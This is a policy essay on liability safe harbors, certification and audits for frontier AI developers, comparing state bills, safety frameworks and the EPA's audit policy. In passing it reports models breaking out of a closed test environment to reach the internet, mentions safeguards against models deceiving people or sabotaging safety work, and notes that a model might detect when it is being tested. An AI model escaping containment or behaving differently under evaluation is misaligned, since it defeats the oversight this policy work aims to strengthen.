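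Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* predicted that Ohio's law would encourage a race to the bottom, because good security depends on current practice and on the needs of each business. Supporters predicted that it would persuade more companies to protect their data. Eight years later, there appears to be no published study of whether the law made breaches rarer or more common. Such a study would be difficult, since large companies operate in many states and the law's defense covers only claims brought in Ohio courts or under Ohio law. State cybersecurity safe harbors are a useful model for drafting an AI law, but without such a study they are not evidence that one would work.

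### What AI developers have to publish

Unlike Ball's proposal and Ohio's HB 628, Illinois's SB 3444 would let a developer qualify just by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report. BillTrack50 (2026) lists two other ways to qualify: accepting the European Union's safety requirements or reaching an agreement with a federal agency. Either might bring in outside checks, but a developer could choose whichever option was cheapest. The bill has been in the Illinois Senate's Assignments Committee since May 2026.

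No US developer has yet received a liability shield in exchange for publication, so its effects are unknown. But California's SB 53 shows what developers write when their documents have legal force. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, though SB 53 leaves its content largely to them. They must also report some incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Fortune (2026). Violations can lead to fines of up to $1 million each.

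### What reviewers found in the documents

The frameworks give developers wide discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, work that critics fear a safe harbor would discourage.

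The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues compared a young industry with much older ones. But a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have promised far more without inventing anything. The study scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it writes.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring conduct. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, including testing by outsiders and protection of their models from theft. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' own publications for evidence. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Apple 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On protecting the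 trained model, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero meant that the company had not published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024. A company with excellent security might reasonably keep the details secret, so the low security score probably reflects limited disclosure more than weak security. The study could also have scored companies too high, since it relied on their own accounts of what they had done.

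Companies also revise their safety commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's explanation of a revision mentioned the changes. In eight revisions that came with an explanation, it counted 392 changes to what a commitment required. The explanations did not clearly identify 64 percent of these changes. They named only the general topic of about half of those and omitted the rest, which made up 30 percent of all changes.

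Of the existing commitments that changed, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies did not identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. In one case, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that speeds up research and gave a doubling of the earlier rate as an example. It removed this example in a revision that it described as sharpening its capability levels.

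Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and AI models made the other checks, so no second person has confirmed the judgments. Some weaker commitments may also be sensible corrections. SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification when it makes a material change, but the company can describe the general purpose of the revision without listing what it removed. Zhu recommends requiring companies to list every change.

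The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July 2026 review of nine companies, gave better grades for communication than for safety work. The highest grade was B+ for sharing information and C+ for assessing risk. These grades are experts' judgments about different things, so the gap is only suggestive. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also concluded that the largest companies had weakened key commitments.

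### Disputes over broken promises

A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's promises with particular releases. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has done most of this work.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, said this classification meant "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project objected that OpenAI had left out safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI answered that it needed those only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording of its safety framework was ambiguous on this point. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to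 measure that ability and relied on indirect tests.

If OpenAI interpreted the sentence correctly, it broke no promise. But the company wrote the ambiguous sentence, interpreted it after building the model, and judged whether the model met the condition. A developer could do all of this in good faith and still end up with a safeguard that never applies when following it would be inconvenient.

A second dispute was more directly about paperwork. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out risk tiers for four dangers, including loss of control over a model. The company was supposed to assign each new model a tier for each danger. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published any tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra by mid-September. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

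The missing tiers do not prove that OpenAI neglected safety. It had assessed both models under its separate Preparedness Framework and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. The omission is harder to excuse for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. In July OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet.

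xAI had set itself a numerical limit. It would not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a particular honesty test. A week after publishing that rule, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and said the rule did not apply to coding models. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes this case for the Midas Project, and adds that a later xAI model scored 49 percent. A precise promise made the exception easy to see, but it did not stop the release.

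### One document for the law and another for the company

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have two safety documents. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework covers specific regulatory obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher complains that Anthropic's compliance framework defines risk levels but ties none of them to binding safeguards.

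Critics see this as proof that companies will legally commit to as little as they can. A less damning explanation is that if a state can fine a company for breaking its own rules, any competent lawyer will advise the company to keep ambitious rules out of the binding document. Publishing those rules separately is better than deleting them. Under either explanation, punishing broken promises without setting a minimum encourages companies to promise less.

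Voluntary commitments can also put pressure on a developer's risk judgments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments, but his account is still a good reason to have someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

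### When publication restrains a developer

The best defense of required documents is that they made all of this criticism possible. Nobody could have noticed OpenAI's missing tiers if it had never published the tiers it meant to use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, supports SB 53 on these grounds. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can use the evidence to write better rules later, which makes this a sensible way to start when nobody knows what the rules should be.

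The argument depends on checking, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks are still limited, and that no standardized external audits exist. A nonprofit can see from a website that a risk tier is missing, but only someone with access to the developer's records can find out whether a red-teaming exercise lasted six weeks or two days, or whether managers had already set the release date. The audits in Gujarat show that this person also needs a reason to report the findings honestly.

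The penalty for breaking a promise must also exceed the savings from breaking it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run the six-week test before each release. Skipping the test saves $2 million, but the largest fine under SB 53 for one violation is $1 million. A developer that cared only about that fine would skip the test even if it were certain to be caught. Regulators might count several violations in one release, which would raise the total fine, and bad publicity could add to the developer's losses.

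If the legal penalty is too small, customers may not make up the difference. Supporters of data breach disclosure laws expect shoppers to abandon careless companies. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined a large breach at a US retailer and found no evidence that the retailer's revenue fell. The study covered only one company, and businesses choosing an AI model may be more careful than shoppers, though mainly about dangers to themselves.

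Courts can penalize developers heavily for misleading safety documents. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to make sure their safety documents match their conduct.

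Giving developers a liability shield in return for publishing documents would weaken that reason. Under ordinary negligence law, someone injured in the attack on the power company could show the jury that the developer had promised to run the six-week test and then skipped it. Under SB 3444, the same evidence would help only if it proved that the developer had been reckless. A developer that had merely forgotten its promise would be protected, partly because it had published the promise.

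## Designs meant to keep testing worthwhile beyond the requirement

A legislature can offer developers less than a full liability shield in return for accepting outside checks. It can leave part of their liability in place, protect them only against certain risks, or withdraw the protection when a model changes. It can also raise the requirement as testing improves, or reserve protection for developers that find and fix problems. Each design fixes some of the full shield's weaknesses but not others, and most make the offer less attractive to developers.

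### Leaving part of the liability in place

A discount on damages leaves a developer some legal reason to exceed the requirement, and the four levels of safety used earlier show how large the discount can be. Suppose courts apply strict liability and would make a developer pay for all the harm it causes. At level 1 or higher, the developer pays only a share s. In millions of dollars, level 1 then costs it 5 + 20s and level 2 costs 10 + 10s. Level 2 is cheaper if

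10s > 5,

so more than half of the liability must remain. A 40 percent discount would leave the developer at level 2, and a 60 percent discount would move it down to level 1.

The one-half figure comes from this precaution, which costs $5 million and prevents $10 million of harm. The six-week test costs $2 million and prevents $6 million, so it stays worthwhile until the developer's share falls to a third. A test that cost $5 million and prevented $6 million would need a share of five-sixths. Discounts therefore first discourage the precautions that prevent the least harm per dollar. Under negligence law, a developer at level 2 pays no damages, so only a quarter of the liability has to remain, provided that a careless developer pays for the whole accident.

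Real developers may not expect to pay for all the harm they cause, even without a discount. One that expects to pay for 60 percent of it would drop to level 1 if the discount were more than a sixth. A legislature can't easily find out what developers expect, so it can't calculate a safe discount. But it can offer a larger reward for a higher level of safety. The next table shows which level a developer chooses under strict liability, depending on r, the share of the harm it would expect to pay for without any protection.

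| Protection offered | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | r below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Immunity at level 1 | Below 0.125 | Above 0.125 | Never |
| 30% discount at level 1 or higher | Below 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.71 | Above 0.71 |
| 40% discount at level 1, immunity at level 2 | Below 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.42 | Above 0.42 |

The plain 30 percent discount does less damage than immunity, but it still lowers safety for developers between 0.5 and 0.71. Under the graded rule in the last row, no developer does less than it would without protection, and some do more. But the legislature must then define two levels and set the higher one roughly where society would want it.

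Schwartzstein and Shleifer also recommend reduced damages in some cases, but for a different purpose. In their model, a company the regulator has approved should expect to pay less in damages than the precaution would cost. Damages that low don't make the company take the precaution. They only keep some companies with unsafe products out of the market without driving away those with safe ones. Their theory therefore does not support using discounts to keep certified developers testing.

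A rebuttable presumption of due care lowers a developer's chance of losing a lawsuit but not the damages it owes if it loses. It can be a better design than a discount on damages, because a discount applies even to a developer that skipped an obviously worthwhile test. Under the presumption, a plaintiff who proves that a careful developer would have run the test still recovers full damages. The design fails if proof of carelessness cannot rebut the presumption, as under Ohio's HB 628.

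California's new law makes an audit only one piece of evidence, which keeps almost all of the ordinary incentive to test. But developers get little of the certainty they want, and juries still have to judge technical disputes. The final text of SB 813 offers a more modest benefit by requiring the state agency, where practicable, to accept audits and reports that companies have already prepared to meet similar requirements, which would save some duplicated work.

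Exclusions for extreme misconduct preserve less of the incentive to test. If developers lose the shield only for recklessness, they have a reason to stay ignorant of risks, as they would have had under Illinois's SB 3444. An exclusion for gross negligence is better, since many courts ask how far the conduct fell below ordinary care and not only what the defendant knew. Under that rule, a developer that did no cybersecurity testing at all might lose its protection, but one that had passed a long list of tests and skipped only the six-week test would probably keep it.

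Ball's idea of ending the shield above a damage threshold would give the developer more reason to run that test. A $3 billion attack is far above his example threshold of $500 million, so the developer would keep its full legal incentive to prevent one. It would have no such incentive to prevent a series of attacks that each fell below the threshold. A court would also need an estimate of the damage to know which rule applied, and Ball suggests that the statute name a neutral party to provide it.

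Little direct evidence shows how companies respond to partial protection. Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents dropped after states reduced doctors' liability, which suggests that even partial cuts in liability can matter, but a legislature can't use that finding to choose between a 20 and a 40 percent discount.

### Protecting only the tested risks

A developer protected from liability for every kind of harm has less reason to work on risks the tests leave out. Ohio's HB 628 addresses this by limiting the presumption to risks that a certifier has checked. In the earlier model, where a developer divides its effort between listed tests and other safety work, a full shield reduced the other work from 4 units to zero. Narrow protection would prevent part of that fall, because the developer would still be liable for untested risks. But the reward for passing the listed tests would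 remain, and that reward alone cut the other work to 2 units.

A developer's reason to keep testing depends largely on how broadly the certificate describes a risk. If it covers "cyberattacks", it protects the developer after the attack on the power company, even if nobody tested the model with requests split into small steps. If it covers only direct requests to break into a network, the developer remains liable and has a reason to run the six-week test. HB 628 requires the attorney general to identify the risks "expressly and specifically" in each certifier's license, according to Maisva, but does not settle how narrowly to define each one.

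Ball also thinks protection should match the requirement. He would shield developers from civil rights claims only if certifiers began to check for algorithmic bias. But his categories are whole areas of law, so a certified developer would have the same protection from liability for every kind of customer misuse, whether or not anyone had tested for it.

If the categories were very narrow, lawyers would argue over which risk caused the injury. They might dispute, for example, whether a cyberattack, a failure of the model's safeguards, or an error by the power company's own AI system caused the blackout. A certificate that covered few real disputes would also be of little use to a developer, as the Oregon study of malpractice guidelines suggests.

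HB 628 includes one way to learn about risks that its certificates don't cover. In its annual report, each certifier must describe risks beyond those it is licensed to verify, and judge whether existing safeguards are adequate. The descriptions are anonymous, so a customer could not tell which model had the problem. But the attorney general could use them to decide which risks future licenses should cover.

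### Protection that can lapse

A developer may change a model soon after a certifier has tested it. Ball notes that developers release small updates almost weekly. An old certificate could then protect a version the certifier never tested.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose "live certification". Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. It would also define which changes require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would drop to a lower level or carry a warning until the auditor had completed the review.

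A company that updates its system weekly could not run the six-week test on every update, because 52 updates would require 312 weeks of testing a year. Brundage and colleagues instead propose timing each check by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's safety culture and management once or twice a year, review major training runs and releases as they happened, and use automated monitoring for a system's everyday behavior. They estimate, with what they describe as very high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. Continuous access and specialized verification could cost several million dollars a year.

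Information security and aviation already make certification depend on continued compliance. In information security, certified organizations must keep up their security controls, and in aviation, a company that no longer meets its requirements must have its approval amended. These examples show that certificates that can lapse are workable, but not that they make companies safer. They are harder to apply to AI, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, because there is no agreement on how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new certificate.

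A rule that suspended the certificate after every change could delay repairs, because a developer that discovered a weakness might wait for the next scheduled review before fixing it. A legislature could avoid this by letting protection continue for a short period after an urgent safety fix, as long as the developer reported the fix at once.

HB 628's presumption also depends on what happens after certification. It does not apply if a developer knows about a danger and does not disclose it, or fails to make a correction it was ordered to make. These exceptions work well against a developer that finds a danger and hides it.

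The conditions for losing the presumption work badly against a developer that never looks for problems. Suppose a model has had a weakness from the beginning, and its developer never runs the six-week, $2 million test that would reveal it. The developer has not identified a new risk or learned of a shortcoming, the risk has not changed, and the certifier has not ordered a correction because it does not know about the weakness either. The developer therefore keeps the presumption. A competitor that runs the test and stays silent can lose it. One that runs the test, reports the weakness and repairs it keeps the presumption but pays for the test and the repair, so skipping the test is the cheapest way to stay protected.

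HB 628 lets certifiers correct this. They must propose requirements for continuing risk monitoring, and they could make regular, open-ended red-teaming an express condition of the certificate. A developer that skipped the red-teaming would then be in breach even if it knew of no danger. However, the bill does not require certifiers to be this specific, and developers may prefer certifiers that are less so.

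Even then, the victim would have to prove that the breach caused the injury. Suppose the test finds this kind of weakness 60 percent of the time (an invented figure) and developers always fix what they find. That might persuade a jury in an ordinary civil case, but it would probably fall short of the clear and convincing evidence that HB 628 requires.

A legislature could add an exception to the safe harbor for risks that the developer would have discovered through reasonable testing. Juries would then have to decide what testing was reasonable, and avoiding such decisions is much of the purpose of a safe harbor. A compromise would require a fixed amount of searching for risks each year by outside specialists who choose their own methods. The developer would know in advance how much searching it had to pay for, but not what the specialists would try. Brundage and colleagues regard loosely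 structured red-teaming as essential for finding new weaknesses, even when most of an audit follows a standard procedure.

### A requirement that keeps rising

When a requirement keeps up with best practice, a developer that does only the minimum still has to improve. SB 813 directs California's agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and best practice change. HB 628 would let certifiers update their tests faster. If the attorney general later rejected a change, the certifier would have 30 days to revise its plan and to consider whether it must reassess models it approved in the meantime.

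Updating the required tests addresses the problem of obsolete tests more directly than weakening the protection does, but it makes the legal position less stable. A requirement to use "the best available methods" would leave the developer unsure what a court would accept, much as negligence law does now. Publishing a new list of tests once or twice a year would preserve more certainty, but the list would be slightly out of date.

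A more serious objection is that developers may hide advances that would raise the standard. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and invents the six-week test. If it tells its certifier, the certifier may require the test for every release, at a cost of $8 million a year. If it says nothing and has full immunity for meeting the current list, it can save the money. A developer that is still liable may run the test in private but keep the method from competitors, whose models could then cause harm that the test would have prevented.

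A developer that invents a better safety test can also have reasons to disclose it. If it can run the test for $500,000 while its competitors would have to pay $2 million, it may lobby for everyone to use the test. Researchers like to publish, and customers may reward a company that leads on safety. It is therefore uncertain how often developers would hide their methods, but a legislature should not rely on them to volunteer every improvement.

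Certifiers that work with several developers can compare their methods and adopt the best ones. Ball adds that companies might violate antitrust law by sharing information directly, so they need an intermediary. Under SB 813, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A competitor may well show that a supposedly impractical test is practical. But the companies could also agree among themselves that the current standard is demanding enough, which is a good reason to include independent experts.

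A legislature can instead tie protection to measured outcomes, so that setting up a committee with no influence brings no protection. HB 628 requires each certifier to name its outcome measures, starting values, targets and data sources. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge certifiers by the number of incidents in which their clients' models injure people or damage property. Like Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, this approach would work better for common harms than for rare attacks. Counting reported incidents would also reward developers that made incidents harder to report.

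Auditors could use hidden tests to measure rarer dangers, recording how often new attempts to misuse a model succeed without waiting for a real attack. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to look at, keep or train on the test material without the auditor's consent. That would make the measure harder to game, although a model might still detect that it was being tested.

### Protecting what developers find and fix

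The designs so far do little to ease a developer's fear that its own test results will be used against it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that reviews showing a company knew of a danger and did not respond may help establish negligence. A legislature can address this fear by rewarding developers that find and fix problems, while leaving them liable for harm they go on to cause.

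The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used this approach since 1995. Its Audit Policy reduces or eliminates civil penalties for violations that a company finds in its own audits and voluntarily discloses, as *Outsider Oversight* (2022) explains in a comparison of auditing programs. The policy is a formal statement of how the agency will act, not a law, according to NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?*, a guide for companies.

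To qualify for relief from EPA penalties, a company normally has to report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. The EPA does not waive penalties for repeated violations or for those that caused serious actual harm, and it can still collect the money a company saved by breaking the rules. Injured neighbors can still sue. A company that finds a leaking tank therefore has a reason to report and repair it, and still has a reason to prevent the next leak.

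Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether companies that used the policy became cleaner. Their matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed violations. They compared each disclosing facility with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They counted toxic releases caused by accidents and other abnormal events, which better internal monitoring might prevent.

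After disclosing a violation, facilities had 20 percent fewer of these releases than the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. The improvement was concentrated among facilities with clean records, whose releases fell by 23 percent. Releases at facilities with recent violations fell by 7 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Inspectors also visited the disclosing facilities 17 percent less often, and this reduction also went to those with clean records.

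The published version of the paper, Toffel and Short (2011), reported that companies that disclosed violations also improved their compliance with regulations. This is encouraging, but companies chose whether to disclose, and a new manager who took pollution seriously might have both reported an old violation and prevented new accidents. Companies that disclosed and those that didn't had similar trends before the disclosures, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Another limitation is that the companies counted their own releases.

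Not every comparison has favored the policy. In the chemical industry, plants that used it had much the same emissions trends afterwards as plants that did not. Many disclosures have been about missing or late reports rather than serious pollution. A similar rule for AI might produce many disclosures about paperwork and few about dangerous models.

State laws offer a more direct comparison of strong and weak protection. Some states kept companies' environmental audits out of court, which is known as privilege, and some gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they reported. Guerrero and Innes studied industries in different states between 1989 and 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently by encouraging companies to audit themselves. Sweeping immunity increased pollution because companies had less reason to prevent it.

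This is some of the best evidence for distinguishing between kinds of safe harbor, because protecting companies that check themselves had opposite effects depending on how much the protection excused. The evidence concerns fines for pollution, not lawsuits over AI, and states that adopted sweeping immunity may have differed in other ways. But it fits the theory that a legislature can stop penalizing companies for looking for problems while still penalizing them for causing harm.

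This kind of protection works only if companies expect to be penalized without it. Toffel and Short note earlier findings that facilities were more likely to disclose violations when regulators had recently scrutinized them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that companies with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. They concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

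For AI, a legislature could reduce fines for a developer that promptly reports and repairs a weakness, and could stop plaintiffs from using the test report to prove negligence. US federal courts already apply a similar rule after accidents, when a plaintiff generally cannot use a company's later safety improvements to a product to prove that the company had been negligent. The developer should lose the protection if it releases the model without repairing the weakness, because the report is then evidence that it knew about the danger and chose to ignore it.

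Brundage and colleagues define safe harbors similarly, as reduced penalties or immunity for organizations that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. However, their main recommendation would protect outside researchers and auditors. Without that protection, an auditor might refuse to examine a risky model for fear that the developer would sue if bad results lowered its share price. A researcher who tested a model's safeguards by splitting an attack into small steps might lose their account if the developer mistook the work for misuse.

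Researchers would receive protection only if they followed agreed rules, disclosed weaknesses responsibly and avoided misusing sensitive information. If challenged, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for a law. The design would increase the number of people looking for dangers without changing the developer's own liability. Its main drawback is that an attacker might claim to be a researcher, so the rules would have to be clear beforehand.

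The proposal is much more cautious about protecting developers. Its contributors include Ball, who favors a shield, and Gabriel Weil, who opposes broad ones, though contributors do not necessarily agree with everything in it. The paper argues that any shield should be very narrow, and that the case for one is strongest for deliberate misuse that a developer could not plausibly have prevented even with the best practices. Such a developer would usually have a good defense under negligence law anyway, so the shield would mainly save it legal costs. The paper warns against giving companies "something for nothing" by offering broad protection in return for shallow audits.

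Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, a defendant is not liable for a violation it discovered through testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from others. A defendant that substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks is also not liable for a violation it discovered through an internal review. The act bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or crime, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

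The defense improves on a fixed list because a developer can use whatever test finds the problem. It also does not prevent an injured person from suing for negligence, so developers still have a legal reason to run the six-week test. But the reward for testing is probably small, because the act's bans mostly depend on intent, such as intent to encourage crime, and red-teaming is unlikely to reveal a developer's own intent. The defense also does not expressly require the defendant to fix what it found, though a separate provision gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. The law took effect in January 2026, too recently to show whether it leads to more testing.

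### Whether developers would accept less

Ball objects that weaker protection would lead some developers to decline to join, and he is probably right. In the example, immunity at level 1 attracts careless developers that expect to pay for as little as 12.5 percent of the harm they cause, while a 30 percent discount attracts none that expect to pay for less than about 19 percent. The EPA's experience suggests the same. The Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ) noted that the agency's Audit Policy had drawn only a tiny percentage of companies.

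Low uptake matters most if a voluntary certificate is the only way to get a careless developer tested. Suppose a startup has a powerful model, little money and no fear of lawsuits. If it turns down a certificate that would only modestly reduce its liability, the model may be released without any outside testing. Stronger protection might persuade some startups like this to get certified, although one with almost nothing to lose would ignore even full immunity.

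Low uptake matters much less when the developers that don't seek a certificate are already careful, because they remain liable and may run the same tests anyway. Low uptake hardly matters where testing is compulsory. Counting certificates is therefore a poor way to judge a law. A law that offered full protection from liability in return for passing an easy test would attract many developers, including some that would test less once they were protected.

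Easy terms also make a certificate less informative. Toffel and Short argue that joining a voluntary program reveals a company's quality only if joining is too difficult or expensive for bad companies. Governments often try to attract companies by making it easy and cheap to join, which destroys the program's value as a signal. Customers would learn very little from an AI certificate that every developer could easily obtain.

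Some developers may join even without full immunity. Ball thinks the reputation a certificate brings may be far more valuable to AI companies than avoiding a government fine, especially when they sell to regulated businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have already let government institutes in the United States and Britain test models before release, without a liability shield. Brundage and colleagues write that only a few developers take part in such voluntary testing, and that those developers largely decide how much access to give and when.

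Government purchasing rules and lower insurance premiums would also give developers a reason to have their models audited, without reducing what they owe the people they harm. Brundage and colleagues would require audits of AI systems that public agencies buy, with stricter rules for health and defense. Insurers could charge less for models that had passed a good audit. Neither measure would reach every developer, since some do not sell to governments or carry insurance for these risks.

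A law might combine a presumption of due care for specific risks with a duty to keep searching and protection for problems the developer repairs. All of these designs would still need safeguards against lenient certifiers, such as assigning certifiers at random and repeating tests.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate as evidence, or a weak presumption of due care | Stopping at the requirement; relying on a lenient certificate | Fear that test results will help plaintiffs | Less certainty, so fewer developers may join |
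| Discounted damages | Stopping at the requirement, if enough liability remains | Neglect of precautions that are only just worthwhile | Less compensation for victims |
| No protection for recklessness or gross negligence | Extreme carelessness | Ordinary carelessness | Disputes over how careless the developer was |
| Protection only for tested risks | Loss of liability for untested risks | Doing the minimum on tested risks | Disputes over which risk caused the harm |
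| Protection that lapses | Outdated certificates; hidden or unrepaired dangers | Failure to look for dangers, unless searching is a condition | Repeated reviews and possible delays to safety fixes |
| Requirement that follows best practice | Outdated tests | Concealment of better methods | A less predictable standard |
| Requirement based on outcomes | Programs that exist only on paper | Rare disasters | Reliable data and protection against gaming |
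| Protection for problems found and fixed | Fear of looking for dangers | Poor follow-through by careless companies | Lost fines and continued enforcement |
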